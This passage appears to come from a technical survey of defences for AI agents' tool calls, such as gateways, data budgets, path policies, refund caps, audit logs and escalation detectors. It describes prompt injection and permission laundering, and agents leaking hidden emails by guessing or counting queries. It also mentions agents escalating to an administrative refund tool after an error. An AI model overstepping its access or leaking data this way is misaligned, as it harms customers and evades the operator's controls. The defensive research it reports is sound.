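OBPE first removes whole records that the policy doesn't allow. It does this before removing any fields because the gateway may need a field that is later hidden, such as the customer's number, to decide whether a record belongs in the answer. It then removes fields and masks sensitive values in the rest, including text that matches a pattern, such as a password. Finally, it cleans up the surrounding information, which can include error messages and counts.

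Millstone and colleagues added these controls in stages to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With controls only on calls and whole records, 46.7 percent of trials had no security failure. Removing fields raised this to 69.4 percent. Masking whole fields and limiting which fields the agent could write to brought it to 88.6 percent, and masking patterns in text to 100 percent. They don't claim that patterns would catch every secret in free text.

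To remove a field, the gateway needs to know the structure of the answer, which many tools don't declare. Millstone and colleagues cite a count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers described their output. For the others, the shop would have to write a description and update it whenever the tool changed.

Filtering can also mislead the assistant. If it receives only orders from the last two years, it may tell the customer that she has never placed any others. Warning that the list is incomplete would help her, but in other cases a warning could reveal that protected records exist.

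### The 3,621 trials

The main test used 71 tasks in 35 scenarios. Agents worked with mock versions of Jira (task tracking) and ServiceNow (support requests). Millstone and colleagues ran each task three times under 17 combinations of model and defence, for a total of 3,621 trials. The main comparison used four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. One group of agents had six data-handling rules in its prompt, and the other had the same rules plus OBPE.

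A trace failure means the log shows that protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or the backend carried out a forbidden action. A separate model judged whether the agent had done the requested work. The rates below are percentages of trials.

| Outcome | No rules or OBPE | Rules in the prompt | Rules and OBPE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trace failure | 63.3 | 57.6 | 0.2 |
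| Protected data reached the model | 55.1 | 52.1 | 0.0 |
| Exact value in the answer | 27.5 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| Forbidden backend action | 8.1 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2 | 79.1 | 60.9 |
| Allowed work done safely | 19.1 | 22.0 | 58.9 |

The prompt rules mostly changed what the agents wrote in their answers. Protected data still reached the model in more than half of the trials, so it could have affected later calls.

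Trace failures fell by 57.4 percentage points, from 57.6 to 0.2 percent, but the paper's main estimate of the reduction is 41.2 points. The scenarios had between one and twelve tasks, so the larger ones had more influence on the simple rates. For the main estimate, Millstone and colleagues compared each task with and without OBPE, averaged the differences within each scenario, and then averaged those results across scenarios with equal weight. If OBPE prevented failures in all nine tasks of one scenario and made no difference in a scenario with one task, the average reduction would be 90 points over tasks but 50 over scenarios. The 95 percent confidence interval for the main estimate runs from 27.7 to 54.9 points. OBPE reduced failures in 23 scenarios, made no difference in 11 and increased them in none.

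Task fulfilment fell from 79.1 to 60.9 percent partly because twelve of the 71 tasks requested an action that the policy should refuse or hold, and the agents with OBPE completed none of these. They completed 71.7 percent of the 54 tasks in which OBPE changed the request or the answer, and 90.0 percent of the five in which it changed nothing. Five tasks are too few to show how often OBPE would obstruct ordinary work. More of the allowed work ended safely with OBPE, a gain of 21.8 points by the paired estimate.

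Millstone and colleagues also compared OBPE with a second model that reviewed each message from an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could replace the message. The trace-failure rate was 58.6 percent with the reviewer and 0.0 percent with OBPE, with a paired estimate of the difference of 43.4 points. The reviewer read messages only after the tools had run, so it could not keep data from the agent or undo a backend action. The trace-failure rate counts both as failures, so it strongly favours a defence that acts earlier. But the reviewer also did worse on plain task fulfilment, at 58.7 percent compared with 66.2 percent for OBPE, and needed 930 additional model calls.

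The mock backends let the researchers record every value that reached the model and every change to the data, but they left out complications such as formatted text and nested records. The mock database also processed a combined query incorrectly in 116 trials of the main comparison, and in 65 of these it returned records that the filter should have excluded. Excluding all 116 trials changes the estimate only slightly, to 40.5 points. The results support the order of the checks, but a company would still have to test its own connections to live services.

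### Leaks through permitted answers

In four of the 1,065 trials with full OBPE, the agent's final answer contained an exact protected email address that the model had never received. The agents worked out the address from a person's visible name and the organisation's usual address format, sometimes while explaining why they couldn't disclose it. Removing a field from a service's answer guarantees only that the value isn't in that answer, so the shop can't hide an address that anyone could guess from the customer's name.

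Another agent found parts of a hidden email address by counting records, even though OBPE had removed the addresses from the answers. The agent couldn't read the email field but could still filter by it. A search for addresses containing "@partner" returned two records, and searches for "yara" and "singh" returned one each. The trace measure recorded no failure because no exact value had appeared.

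The gateway could refuse a filter on a field that the agent may not read. Millstone and colleagues warn against banning all such filters, because the policy itself may need one, for example to limit results by customer number, so the gateway would have to apply the ban only to conditions that come from the agent. It could also round the counts, refuse queries about very small groups or limit repeated queries. The researchers tested none of these defences.

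### Approving the exact request

An employee must decide whether to approve the refund of 400 euros on order 1042, using a separate channel that the assistant can't read or write to. Until then, the gateway holds the request, sends nothing to the payment system, and returns only a pending status to the assistant.

The approval must apply only to the stored request. Suppose the gateway recorded only that an employee had approved a refund on order 1042. The assistant could then ask for 450 euros, and the gateway would find an approval for that order. In Redpanda's production system, the gateway ties the decision to a digest of the request, a short code computed from its contents that changes if they do. The gateway also records who decided and which version of the policy applied. After approval, it sends the stored request itself, so the assistant can't alter it.

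In this design, a request ends as approved, rejected or expired, and whichever outcome comes first is final. An approval after the deadline has no effect, and no approval can override a refusal by the owner's policy. The gateway must also avoid paying twice if it crashes just after sending a request. Millstone and colleagues didn't test these parts of the system. Their public prototype stores only part of a held request and never sends it to the backend.

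The facts can change while a request waits. For example, an employee might refund the same lamp over the phone. The shop's gateway should therefore recheck the order, the remaining amount and the claim immediately before sending an approved request.

A tool argument such as `approved_by` doesn't prove that anyone approved the call, because the model fills it in. A customer could write that a manager had agreed to the refund, and the model could copy the manager's name into the call. The gateway should ignore the argument and look for the approval in a record that only the approval system can change. Even a token from a real approval system may not be enough. *When Approval Becomes Execution* (Shi and Mou, 2026) reports that a simulated document service accepted such a token without checking that the requester, approver, document, action, recipient and purpose all matched.

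The employee also has to know what she is approving. The gateway should show her the order, customer, amount and any earlier refunds from the shop's own records, since planted text could have influenced the assistant's summary. She also needs time to read these details. Li and colleagues point out that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts, and Millstone and colleagues recommend reviewing the policy when the number of held requests rises. If employees approve nearly every refund between 50 and 80 euros, the shop could raise the limit to 80 so they can check larger refunds more carefully.

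## Following data and limits across a chain of calls

A gateway that decides on each request separately can approve every step of a harmful sequence, as with `get_order` and `send_email` earlier. A leak is harder to trace if the assistant rewrites the data on the way. Suppose the shop lets its assistant email outside addresses because people without an account also ask about deliveries. The assistant reads order 1042 for the customer who placed it, fetches the public page on delivery times, summarises both, and emails the summary to a stranger whose address came from a planted instruction. The rules permit each call, but the email sends the customer's order details outside the shop. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this permission laundering, in which a restricted value passes through permitted calls until it reaches a sink it should never reach.

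Faults of this kind are common in agent software. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites an automated search of 20 open-source agent applications that confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, 302 of which needed more than one tool. It also cites an attack method that spreads a harmful goal over several prompts. Each prompt scored below 2 percent for harmfulness, but the full sequences succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against eight models.

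To stop the email, the gateway has to record that part of the summary came from an order. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping this record of sources separate from the record of who delegated authority to whom, and checking both at every call. The tokens described earlier supply the delegation record. Enforcing a limit on the total value of refunds also requires a running total, and Surapani and colleagues count such limits among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

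### Budgets that can only shrink

ChainCaps is a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers. It gives every value that enters the agent's work a budget, the set of sinks that the value may still reach. Each entry in a budget has two parts:

*s* = (*op*, *scope*)

The operation *op* might be sending email, and the *scope* might limit recipients to addresses at the shop's own domain. A budget that contains a scope also contains every narrower scope within it, so permission to email the whole domain includes permission to email one colleague there.

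The shop's developers set an initial budget, Init(*o*), for each origin *o*, such as the order database. They also write a manifest for each tool, a declaration of what it reads, what it can affect and where its output may go. The manifest includes Pass(*t*), the largest budget that any output of tool *t* may have. If the tool turns inputs *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>k</sub> into an output *y*, ChainCaps applies the transfer rule:

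*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*<sub>k</sub>)

The symbol ∩ keeps only the entries that all the sets share. In the shop, with a summarising tool whose manifest adds no limit of its own, the budgets would be:

| Value | Reply to the customer | Customer database | Outside email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1042 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public delivery page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of both | Yes | Yes | No |

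Before a call that has an effect, ChainCaps works out from the arguments *a* which sink the call needs, Req(*t*, *a*). It also collects *D*(*a*), the values that contributed to those arguments. The sink rule allows the call only if every one of these values may reach that sink:

Req(*t*, *a*) ∈ *B*(*x*) for every *x* ∈ *D*(*a*)

The planted email needs permission to write to an outside address. The summary's budget doesn't include that permission, so ChainCaps blocks the email, but the assistant can still show the customer the summary. If she wants her order details sent to her insurer, someone with the authority can grant an exception, which Jiang and colleagues call declassification. ChainCaps accepts the exception as a signed token that works once and covers only that request and the data behind it.

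From the two rules, Jiang and colleagues derive a non-amplification theorem. Let *O*(*a*) be all the origins that contributed to a call's arguments, directly or through earlier tools. If ChainCaps allows the call without an exception, then:

Req(*t*, *a*) ∈ Init(*o*) for every *o* ∈ *O*(*a*)

Each value starts with the budget of its origin, and every later step can only remove entries. A sink that remains in the final budget must therefore have been in the initial budget of every origin. This proves that the assistant can't give the order record a destination that the record lacked at the start, however many tools it uses.

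The theorem assumes that every relevant call passes through the proxy, that the proxy can observe how data moves, and that the manifests identify sources and sinks correctly. If a malicious tool server hid one of its effects or declared too large a Pass(*t*), which it could do, the theorem's guarantee would no longer hold for the shop.

### Treating the whole context as an influence

The model often writes the summary itself instead of calling a summarising tool. It has the order and the delivery page in its context, and the proxy can't determine which of them influenced a given sentence. ChainCaps therefore keeps a single budget for the context and intersects it with the budget of each item that enters. Any argument the model writes inherits this budget.

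This prevents leaks, but it also blocks harmless calls. Once the assistant has read order 1042, it can't send anything to an outside address. If the customer asks it to email the public delivery page to her brother, ChainCaps blocks the email, even though it would contain nothing about her order. The shop would face the same problem if it left refunds out of the budget for a contractor's help page to stop the page from causing them. The assistant then couldn't issue any refund in a conversation that had retrieved the page.

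Jiang and colleagues measured what the context budget contributes by replaying 163 recorded runs with parts of ChainCaps removed. Removing the context budget reduced the share of attacks blocked by 7 percentage points, while removing the transfer rule's intersection reduced it by 17 points.

ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45 percent of a set of difficult but harmless tasks. Resetting the context budget between tasks reduced this to 20 percent. An application that resets the budget should clear the model's context at the same time. Otherwise, the model could repeat the order details in the next task, when the restriction no longer applies.

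### Tests of ChainCaps

The main test used 82 tasks, of which 56 contained an attack and 26 were harmless. Jiang and colleagues ran each task three times with five models, both with and without ChainCaps. An attack succeeded if restricted data reached a sink outside its budget or served to authorize one. The figures are percentages:

| Model | Attacks succeeded, no defence | Attacks succeeded, ChainCaps | Harmless tasks completed, ChainCaps |
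|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8 | 4.8 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2 | 3.6 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5 | 3.6 | 96 |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6 | 2.4 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0 | 0.0 | 96 |

Without ChainCaps, all five models completed every harmless task, and adding it had little effect on these tasks. The proxy added only 0.13 milliseconds to a typical call. Jiang and colleagues chose the tasks to provoke permission laundering, so the rates without a defence aren't estimates of how often it happens in ordinary use.

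ChainCaps stopped every attack in seven of the twelve attack categories. The attacks that still succeeded clustered in three of the others. Some hid the data in a script that the agent ran later, and others passed it through a command shell. In both cases the proxy receives the call that starts the program but no record of what the program then does. An assistant like the shop's, which has no tool for running code, would avoid these failures. Planted instructions also succeeded in 8 percent of cases on average, excluding Qwen 3.5.

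In the replay tests, Jiang and colleagues also compared ChainCaps with simplified versions of two other defences. On the GPT-5.1 runs, ChainCaps blocked 59.5 percent of the attack traces. A version of Fides, which gives each value a single label, blocked 16.1 percent, and a version of PFI, which isolates each function, blocked 10.1 percent. Across models, ChainCaps's rate ranged from 24.4 to 63.1 percent, roughly in line with how often attacks succeeded without a defence. The replay figures are therefore more useful for comparing the three approaches than for estimating the share of attacks that ChainCaps stops.

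The quality of the manifests mattered more than the choice of model. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack and completed every harmless task when experts wrote the manifests. With manifests written from a checklist, it blocked 90.9 percent of attacks and still completed every harmless task. With naive manifests, it blocked only 27.3 percent of attacks and completed half of the harmless tasks. These percentages match 10 and 3 attacks out of 11, so the test may have been small, but the gap is wide enough to justify having somebody review each manifest before the shop relies on it.

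Jiang and colleagues provide a program that flags common mistakes, such as a scope that covers every address or a source without a budget. If a tool has no manifest, ChainCaps searches its name and description for words that suggest a sink and blocks the call if it finds any. This search found every sink in a collection of tools but raised many false alarms.

### Rules about paths in SEAgent

SEAgent, the framework that Ji and colleagues proposed in January 2026, keeps a graph instead of budgets. Users, agents, tool calls and document databases are its nodes, and each arrow records that information passed from one to another. Before a tool runs, fixed code compares the graph with a set of written policies. A policy describes a path, sets conditions on the labels along it, and denies the call, allows it or asks the user. One of the four policies in the tests protects against poisoned documents:

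```
Goal deny
Path db:$A -> * -> tool:$B
Rule A.integrity=="UNFILTERED" AND (B.sensitivity!="LOW")
```

The star matches anything in between. If the shop labelled its help pages as unfiltered because contractors edit them, this policy would block the unrequested 30-euro refund that the tool proxy let through earlier. A similar policy starts from an untrusted agent, so it covers the courier's agent even when that agent asks the assistant to make the call.

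The attack success rate against SEAgent was zero on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another set of tasks with planted instructions. Without a defence, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded in 39.1 percent of cases. Ji and colleagues also tested IsolateGPT, a framework that isolates tools from one another. It reduced the AgentDojo rate to 0.8 percent, but attacks succeeded in 43 to 55 percent of cases on an extended InjecAgent when the attacker poisoned documents that IsolateGPT's planning model read.

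The zero rates cover planted text in tool results and retrieved documents. For attacks through other agents, Ji and colleagues worked through one case, the smart lock. They also measured performance with several agents, but without labels or policies, so the test doesn't show how often calls are wrongly blocked.

With a single agent, SEAgent flagged only two harmless tasks as attacks. In both, the agent read Wikipedia, which carried the unfiltered label, and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The shop would probably get many more false alarms. Strangers can write support tickets, so the tickets need the unfiltered label, and a refund is a sensitive action. A policy against planted instructions would deny every refund an agent attempted after reading a ticket.

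The shop could have SEAgent ask for confirmation instead. But the confirmation prompt includes an option to always allow the same pattern, which creates a permanent exception. If someone chose it for a legitimate ticket, a later ticket with planted instructions might follow the same pattern and get through.

SEAgent clears both the graph and the agent's context after it answers each message. If it kept the graph, an earlier web search could make a later, unrelated request look like an attack. Clearing only the graph could leave an instruction such as "grant location access on next request" in the context with no record of its origin. When a new message depends on earlier results, a separate model selects the relevant entries from a stored history, and SEAgent restores their links in the graph. With this memory, average correctness fell from 73.0 to 68.3 percent, and on tasks with two tools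 it fell from 74.4 to 50.0 percent.

Three of the four policies start from an untrusted source, in line with Ji and colleagues' assumption that agents escalate only under attack. If the payment system fails and the assistant switches to an administrative refund tool, as agents did in Yang and colleagues' tests, the path may contain no untrusted source. SEAgent allows any call that no policy matches, so the refund would then go through. ChainCaps doesn't need to assume an attack, because its budgets apply whether an attacker or the model's own mistake sends data to a sink. It would stop the administrative refund only if some data the call depended on had a budget that excluded the refund tool.

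### One classification for the whole session

Schneider and colleagues keep less information than either ChainCaps or SEAgent. Their system gives every tool and resource one of four classifications: public, internal, confidential or restricted. The session takes the highest classification of anything in it, and that classification can only rise:

*C*<sub>session</sub> ← max(*C*<sub>session</sub>, *C*<sub>resource</sub>)

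Before a session begins, the system checks the tools the agent requests. In the default clearance mode, every tool must match the highest classification in the set. Taint mode allows tools with lower classifications, but data classified above public still can't reach a tool that sends data outside.

As the agent works, the system raises the session's classification according to the data the agent reads. Some data is also banned from leaving the organisation, and once the agent reads it, the ban applies to the rest of the session. If the agent then calls a tool that sends data outside, the system blocks the call and ends the session.

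Schneider and colleagues tested the initial check on every combination of 16 tool policies:

| Combinations | Number | Blocked in clearance mode (%) | Blocked in taint mode (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two policies | 120 | 79.2 | 42.5 |
| Three policies | 560 | 95.5 | 60.5 |

These rates depend on how the 16 policies are spread over the four classifications, so another organisation would get different rates. Schneider and colleagues counted combinations at this stage and ran no attacks or ordinary tasks, so the rates don't measure security or lost work. They argue that blocking too much is better than blocking too little, because an organisation can correct a wrongly blocked task but can't take back leaked data.

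Checking tools only in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose one tool may run in network zones A and B, a second in B and C, and a third in A and C. Each pair shares a zone, but no zone is common to all three, so the system rejects the set.

The evidence for the checks during a session is three worked scenarios. In one, an agent reads public documents, queries confidential salary data and then tries to upload a file to the cloud. The system blocks the upload and ends the session. Under the paper's policies, however, the initial check would already have rejected the combination of the database and upload tools, so the scenario demonstrates the later check by itself.

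This approach would be too strict for the shop's assistant. If orders are confidential and `send_email` sends data outside, the initial check rejects the pair in both modes, even if the assistant would email only the customer who placed the order. A ChainCaps budget can allow her address and no others. Jiang and colleagues point out that a system with one label per value needs a separate label for every possible set of permitted sinks. With *m* sinks, that is 2<sup>*m*</sup> labels, or 1,024 for ten sinks, while a budget needs only a yes or no for each sink. The session-wide rule is easier to audit, though, and may suit an internal agent that never has to send out confidential data.

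### Limits on a running total

Budgets and classifications restrict where data can go, but they don't limit how often the assistant acts. Suppose somebody with several accounts reports ninety broken items, and the assistant refunds 45 euros for each. Every refund has its own claim and stays below the 50-euro limit, so the shop pays out 4,050 euros in total without an employee reviewing any of the refunds.

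A cap on the total would stop this early. Let *a* be the amount of the new refund and *a*<sub>i</sub> the amounts of the refunds that the gateway has permitted in the past hour. With an hourly cap of 500 euros, the gateway permits the new refund only if:

*a* + Σ *a*<sub>i</sub> ≤ 500

Eleven refunds of 45 euros come to 495. The twelfth would bring the total to 540, so the gateway refuses it or holds it for an employee.

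AWS offers both kinds of limit in AgentCore Policy, a set of controls for its agent gateway that became generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Its ordinary rules are written in the policy language Cedar and consider only the current request. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* lets one user process refunds of less than 500 dollars. (The accompanying text describes the limit as 500 dollars or less, but the rule refuses exactly 500.) The rule doesn't limit how many of these refunds the user can process.

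For rules about earlier calls, AWS released the language Dogwood in the summer of 2026. Existing Cedar rules still work in it. A Dogwood rule can require an earlier event, count events or add up their amounts within a time window. Simplified and adapted to the shop, a cap might look like this:

```
forbid issue_refund when
  the sum of "amount" over issue_refund requests
  in this session within the last hour,
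  including this request, is more than 500
```

InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that rules with conditions on past events require the gateway to store events and can slow its decisions as the record grows. Cedar's tools for proving facts about a set of rules can't analyse a set that includes such a condition, which AWS gives as its reason for creating a separate language.

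Rules about history can also control where data goes. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives an example in which an agent may transfer money only to an account it looked up earlier in the same session. The shop could similarly restrict `send_email` to addresses the customer database had returned in the conversation. This would stop the agent from sending a receipt to "the address in my ticket" if an attacker had written that address. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* describes a healthcare agent that can't contact outside services after it has read a patient's record. This restriction is similar to Schneider and colleagues' session-wide rule.

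### Simultaneous calls

A total can be wrong if several calls arrive together. AgentCore records a request event when it authorizes a call and a response event when the tool finishes successfully. Suppose the shop has paid 450 euros in the past hour and two more refunds of 45 euros arrive at once. If the rule adds up only completed refunds, each new one appears to bring the total to 495, so both pass and the total reaches 540. If the rule adds up requests, the first new refund counts as soon as AgentCore authorizes it, and the gateway refuses the second.

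InfoQ describes AWS's version of this problem, with three transfers of 2,000 dollars and a cap of 5,000. A rule that counts responses lets all three through, but changing one word so that it counts requests stops the third.

A smaller drawback of counting requests is that a refund still uses up part of the cap if the gateway permits it but the payment system returns an error. The gateway could avoid this by reserving and releasing amounts, as ToolFence does with uses. A shop that runs several copies of its gateway must also have them check and update one shared total in a single step, as with refund claims.

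An AWS example has the same weakness. Each approval is good for one transfer, and the rule permits a transfer if no other has been completed since the approval. Two transfers sent at the same moment would both be permitted, because neither has been completed yet. Counting requests instead of completed transfers wouldn't work, because the current request would block itself. The shop should have its payment system mark an approval as used in the same step that starts the payment.

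AWS also warns about calls that follow each other too quickly. The gateway records a response shortly after a call finishes, so a transfer sent immediately after its approval may arrive before the approval is recorded. An agent should wait for the approval's response before sending the transfer.

### Whose history the gateway counts

AgentCore keeps a separate history for each session, and the application that calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier. A caller who starts a new session also starts a new count. AWS says a per-session limit is "not a security control against a determined caller". The shop's code should therefore set the identifier, so that neither the model nor the customer can choose it.

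The shop must also decide how much each session covers. AWS recommends a new identifier for each conversation, but the customer could then reset the 500-euro cap by opening another chat. With one lasting identifier per customer, the cap would apply across all her chats. A customer with ten accounts would still get ten caps, because AgentCore separates the histories of different authenticated callers even if they share an identifier. A gateway without authentication would combine their histories, but AWS describes limits on such a gateway as only advisory.

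AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes a separate rate limit for each user across all the tools, models and agents behind the gateway. The limit doesn't depend on the session, so starting a new chat wouldn't reset it. But a limit on the number of requests doesn't track the total euros refunded, and if ninety refunds are spread evenly over ten accounts, each account makes only nine requests.

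AWS's *Temporal policies* gives a maximum time window of 24 hours, so a rule can't enforce a monthly total. A policy engine can have up to 25 history-based rules, each with up to three history operators. When a company adds or changes one of these rules, AgentCore ends the active sessions, and new sessions start with an empty history. A customer who had already received 495 euros could then receive another 495 within the same hour.

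A company can also build its own gateway with Dogwood, but AWS intends the published interpreter for testing the language, not for making decisions in a live product. According to InfoQ, the project's documentation requires trusted timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and consistent names for tools and fields. If a developer renamed `issue_refund` to `refund_order`, for example, a rule that counted calls under the old name would miss every new refund. The company must also keep each customer's history separate and decide how long to store it, since it contains sensitive data.

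The shop can cap total refunds most reliably in the payment system, which processes refunds from every session and account and so can keep a single running total. The gateway can still enforce a lower cap for each customer and hold her next refund for an employee to review when she reaches it.

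## Logging, raising alerts and responding

When an employee reviews a held refund, or a customer complains that she never received one, somebody has to reconstruct what the assistant did. MCP doesn't require tool-call logging, as Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026) point out in *ChainWatch*, so the gateway has to keep its own record.

A log can list every call and still lack the details an investigator needs. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes coverage, which is whether an action appears in the log, from fidelity, which is whether its entry has enough fields to reconstruct the action. If the shop's log shows only that the assistant called `get_order` at 14:22, an investigator can't tell which order the assistant read.

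The log must also let investigators trace each agent's actions to a person. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28 percent of organizations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in every environment. The gateway should therefore log both the user and the agent named in the verified credential.

### One record from the shop

Suppose a customer asks for 20 euros back on the broken lamp. The payment system is briefly unavailable and `issue_refund` returns an error. The assistant then tries `admin_refund`, an employees' tool that skips the approval step, and the gateway refuses the call. Its record might be:

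```
{"event": "evt-88214",
 "previous_event": "evt-88213",
 "time": "2026-10-07T14:22:09.142Z",
 "user": "customer-31",
 "agent": "support-assistant",
 "task": "txn-5530",
 "tool": "admin_refund",
 "resource": "order/1042",
 "arguments": {"amount": "20.00", "note": "hmac:7c1e..."},
 "policy_version": "41",
 "rule": "default",
 "decision": "refuse",
 "response_bytes": 0}
```

The `previous_event` field points to the failed `issue_refund` call. Without it, the record would look like an unprovoked attempt to use an employee's powers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar link between a task and the task that called it, so investigators can follow a request from one agent to another. The `task` field holds the transaction identifier of the customer's request.

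Recording the policy version lets an investigator check whether the gateway correctly applied the rules in force that day, even after the shop changes them. A sample record in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) also contains a hash of the decision's context, which helps verify what the decision was based on.

The response size is zero here because the call never reached the payment system. For a read, the response size would help show whether the assistant received one order or ten thousand. If the gateway narrows a request before sending it, the log should include both versions. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) therefore records the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran.

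An attacker who takes over the assistant may try to erase the evidence, so the assistant must not be able to write to the log or delete from it. The gateway can also add a hash of the previous record to each new one, which makes later changes detectable. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all the hashes, so the shop should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system.

### Limiting the private data in the log

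A log of every argument and answer would gather customers' addresses, orders and complaints in one place, and Surapani and colleagues warn that such a log is a valuable target. The record above keeps the amount, which is needed to enforce the refund cap, but replaces the free-text note with a digest. An investigator who finds a suspicious note in a ticket can compute its digest and compare it with the logged one to check whether the assistant sent the same text.

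The digest should depend on a secret key. Otherwise, anyone with the log could hash every possible order number or phone number and look for a match. Nobody can read a planted instruction from a digest, so the shop could keep the encrypted full text of refused and held calls for a few weeks and store only digests for other calls.

Researchers disagree about whether to log the model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log it, including rejected plans. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves it out because its form varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and some model providers may forbid customers to log it. The shop can probably do without it, because an investigator looking for the text that misled the assistant mainly needs the identifiers of the tickets and help pages the assistant had read.

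*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's system for monitoring employees' agents. The system records prompts and reasoning as well as tool calls. Automated scans remove secrets where possible, only security staff can read the data, and Uber keeps it for 13 months.

### Rules that block and detectors that warn

A fixed rule gives the same decision whenever the facts are the same. If an agent requests an order that belongs to somebody else, the gateway can refuse the call without judging intent. A detector estimates how suspicious a call or sequence of calls looks by comparing it with past behaviour or asking a language model. It can catch patterns that no rule covers, but it will also flag some legitimate work.

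Four signals of escalation are visible in the shop's log:

| Signal | What appears in the log | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| First use of an administrative tool | A tool that this agent has never called | Developers have just added it |
| Stronger tool after an error | A failed call, then a tool with wider permissions in the same task | The first tool can't do the job |
| Sweep through records | Many order numbers or unusually large answers | A customer has many orders |
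| Repeated refusals | Several refused calls with changing arguments | A new rule is wrong |

The shop can turn the first two into fixed rules, since no support task needs `admin_refund`. The shop needs both rules. In one of Yang and colleagues' scenarios, an agent had to change a limit in a test environment and called an administrative override as its first action. A rule that checked only for a switch after an error would have missed that call.

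For the other two signals, the shop has to know what is normal. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends learning a separate baseline for each deployment from its mix of tools, call rates and arguments. AWS recommends an alarm for sudden rises in authorization failures. If a rise begins just after a policy change, the new policy is the first thing to check.

Narayan and colleagues combine both approaches in a proposed proxy for MCP. It would turn each call into 20 numbers describing features such as the kind of tool, the sensitivity of the arguments and the time since the last call. A hidden Markov model, which infers unseen states from a sequence of observations, would then assign the call to one of six stages of an attack, from exploring the tools to sending data out. Five rules would check the last ten calls for suspicious progressions. Two of the rules, including one for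 data that the agent reads and then transmits, would block the pending call. The other three would only warn a person.

Narayan and colleagues' banking example shows how hard it is to distinguish an attack from a legitimate request. An agent checks a balance, lists the payees, adds one and transfers money, and the proxy blocks the transfer. But a customer's request to pay a new plumber would lead to the same four calls. They haven't built the system, and they explain that no existing benchmark has the labelled sessions they would need to test it.

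### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose the shop's agents make one million calls a day, of which 50 are escalations. A detector finds 90 percent of the escalations and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the legitimate calls:

True alerts = 0.90 × 50 = 45

False alerts = 0.001 × 999,950 ≈ 1,000

Share of alerts that are true = 45 ÷ 1,045 ≈ 4.3%

The detector misses five escalations, and about 96 percent of its alerts are false. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alert, reviewing them all takes 87 hours of work a day, enough to occupy about eleven people. The false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.0045 percent for half of the alerts to be true.

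If the gateway blocked every flagged call, it would stop about 22 legitimate calls for each escalation. If each wrongly blocked call costs the shop 2 euros, blocking saves money only if the average escalation would cost more than about 44 euros. This calculation leaves out the risk that failed calls push an agent toward stronger tools.

A better remedy is to apply the detector only where escalations are likely. If all 50 escalations occur among 20,000 calls to sensitive tools, the same detector checking only those calls raises 45 true alerts and about 20 false ones, so about 69 percent of its alerts are true.

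The same arithmetic makes published results hard to apply to other systems. In *StepShield* (2026), 8.1 percent of the test cases were rogue behaviour. A language model acting as judge found 95.4 percent of the rogue cases and flagged 5.6 percent of the harmless ones, so about 60 percent of its alerts were true. A detector based on fixed patterns found 86 percent of the rogue cases but flagged 78 percent of the harmless ones, so only 9 percent of its alerts were true. At the judge's rates, the shop's million calls a day would produce about 56,000 false alerts and 48 true ones.

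### Measured results from 2025 and 2026

*TraceAegis*, by Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), uses only gateway logs. It learns the usual order of tool calls from normal runs and splits these sequences into short units. A language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs. The system flags runs that contain an unfamiliar unit or a familiar one under the wrong conditions, such as when a clinic's agent refers a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat department.

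Liu and colleagues built a dataset of 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each of two simulated agents, one for a clinic and one for company purchasing. They don't report a false alarm rate, but their precision, recall and accuracy figures are consistent with a test on 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. If that was the test set, the false alarm rate for the clinic agent was about 3 percent when the system used DeepSeek-V3 and about 36 percent when it used the smaller Gemma-3-27B. The lowest rate was about 1 percent, for the purchasing agent with Gemini 2.0 Flash, but that version missed 14 percent of the abnormal runs.

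In a technology company's own attack exercise, TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 disrupted sequences. Liu and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate for this exercise. All three agents followed a largely fixed workflow. A support assistant's calls vary with each customer's question, so more of its legitimate sequences would look unfamiliar.

Advani (2026) trained a small neural network, *Trajectory Guard*, to judge whether a sequence of steps fits its task and has a plausible order. Each check takes 32 milliseconds. Most of the training and testing data came from harmless runs, and GPT-5 created the abnormal test cases by inserting one to three out-of-place steps into some of them. One inserted step closed a music app in the middle of a search for new releases. Such steps are mistakes, but not necessarily privilege escalations. The network also did worse on longer runs. Its F1 score, which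 combines precision and recall, fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of eleven or more.

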